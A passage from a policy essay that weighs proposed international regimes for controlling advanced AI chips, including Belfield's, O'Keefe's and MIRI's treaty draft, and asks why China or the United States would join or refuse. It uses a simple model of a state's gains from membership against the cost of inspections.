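The present controls may already have used up the goodwill that such a regime needs. Since Belfield and O'Keefe published their proposals in 2024, Washington has added several restrictions, most recently on remote access. If it now proposed a worldwide chip registry, a Chinese official would reasonably ask whether Washington would use it for the next export rule.

Scher and colleagues accept that the parties will distrust each other, and they designed the inspections for that. This reasonably addresses distrust once a treaty is in force, but one party still has to make the first concession. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding restrictions gradually. A seat for China in the regime would probably also do more to win its acceptance than a friendly statement of purpose, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement's promise not to target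 any state, but an agency of American allies would not offer China that seat.

Washington may also refuse to give up its lead. MIRI's team acknowledges that its treaty would require this and that political support for it does not yet exist. The team expects leaders to change their minds if they come to see even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. That is plausible, but American officials have not given loss of control as a reason for the chip rules. Even friendly countries meet resistance to their gaining too much computing power. The Center for a New American Security supports new data centres in the Gulf but wants safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power (CNAS, July 2025).

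Another worry is that states outside the treaty would overtake those that had stopped. MIRI replies that worldwide membership isn't necessary if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This should reassure a government that fears falling behind, but it offers nothing to one that values being ahead. Under the other two proposals, the United States could regulate its developers and still lead, which makes them easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

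An excluded state that makes its own chips has less reason to join any of them. Suppose that membership would give a state A chips, that it could make or smuggle H chips without joining, and that each chip is worth v. If the inspections and limits cost it k, access to chips is a sufficient reason to join only if

v(A − H) > k

Suppose a regime offers a state 100 chips, and the state considers the regime's restrictions as bad as losing 50 chips. If the state can get 10 chips by itself, it gains 90 by joining and should accept. Once it can get 60 by itself, it gains only 40 and should refuse. China still makes far fewer advanced chips than it could use, but it has already turned away American ones for the sake of independence.

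O'Keefe admits that his plan would be seriously weakened if China's chip industry succeeded and China were not a member. Access to chips matters less in the MIRI draft, because nobody could use them for the largest training runs. China's main reason to join would be that the United States had to stop too, and that would still be a reason if China could make its own chips.

Belfield accepts that his agreement could look arrogant, divide the world into states that are allowed a technology and states that are not, and antagonise China further. He replies that the controls already exist, have bipartisan support in the US and will probably last. They cut China off from the most advanced chips, whereas his agreement would at least let it regain access by giving verifiable assurances.

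That is an improvement on a complete refusal. It looked less attractive in early 2026, when Washington was licensing H200s to Chinese companies without any safety conditions and Belfield's inspections would have been a new burden. Now that Nvidia has stopped those shipments and the November rule restricts rented chips as well, his comparison is closer to the choice China faces.

A state that follows Belfield's path still cannot be sure of being able to buy chips. If a country comes into compliance, he writes, the participating states "can reassess", but they would not have to sell it anything. A more believable offer would commit the suppliers in advance to sell to every certified state and give buyers a say in who gets certified. Washington would then have to let American companies supply a certified rival even if the sales narrowed the US lead.
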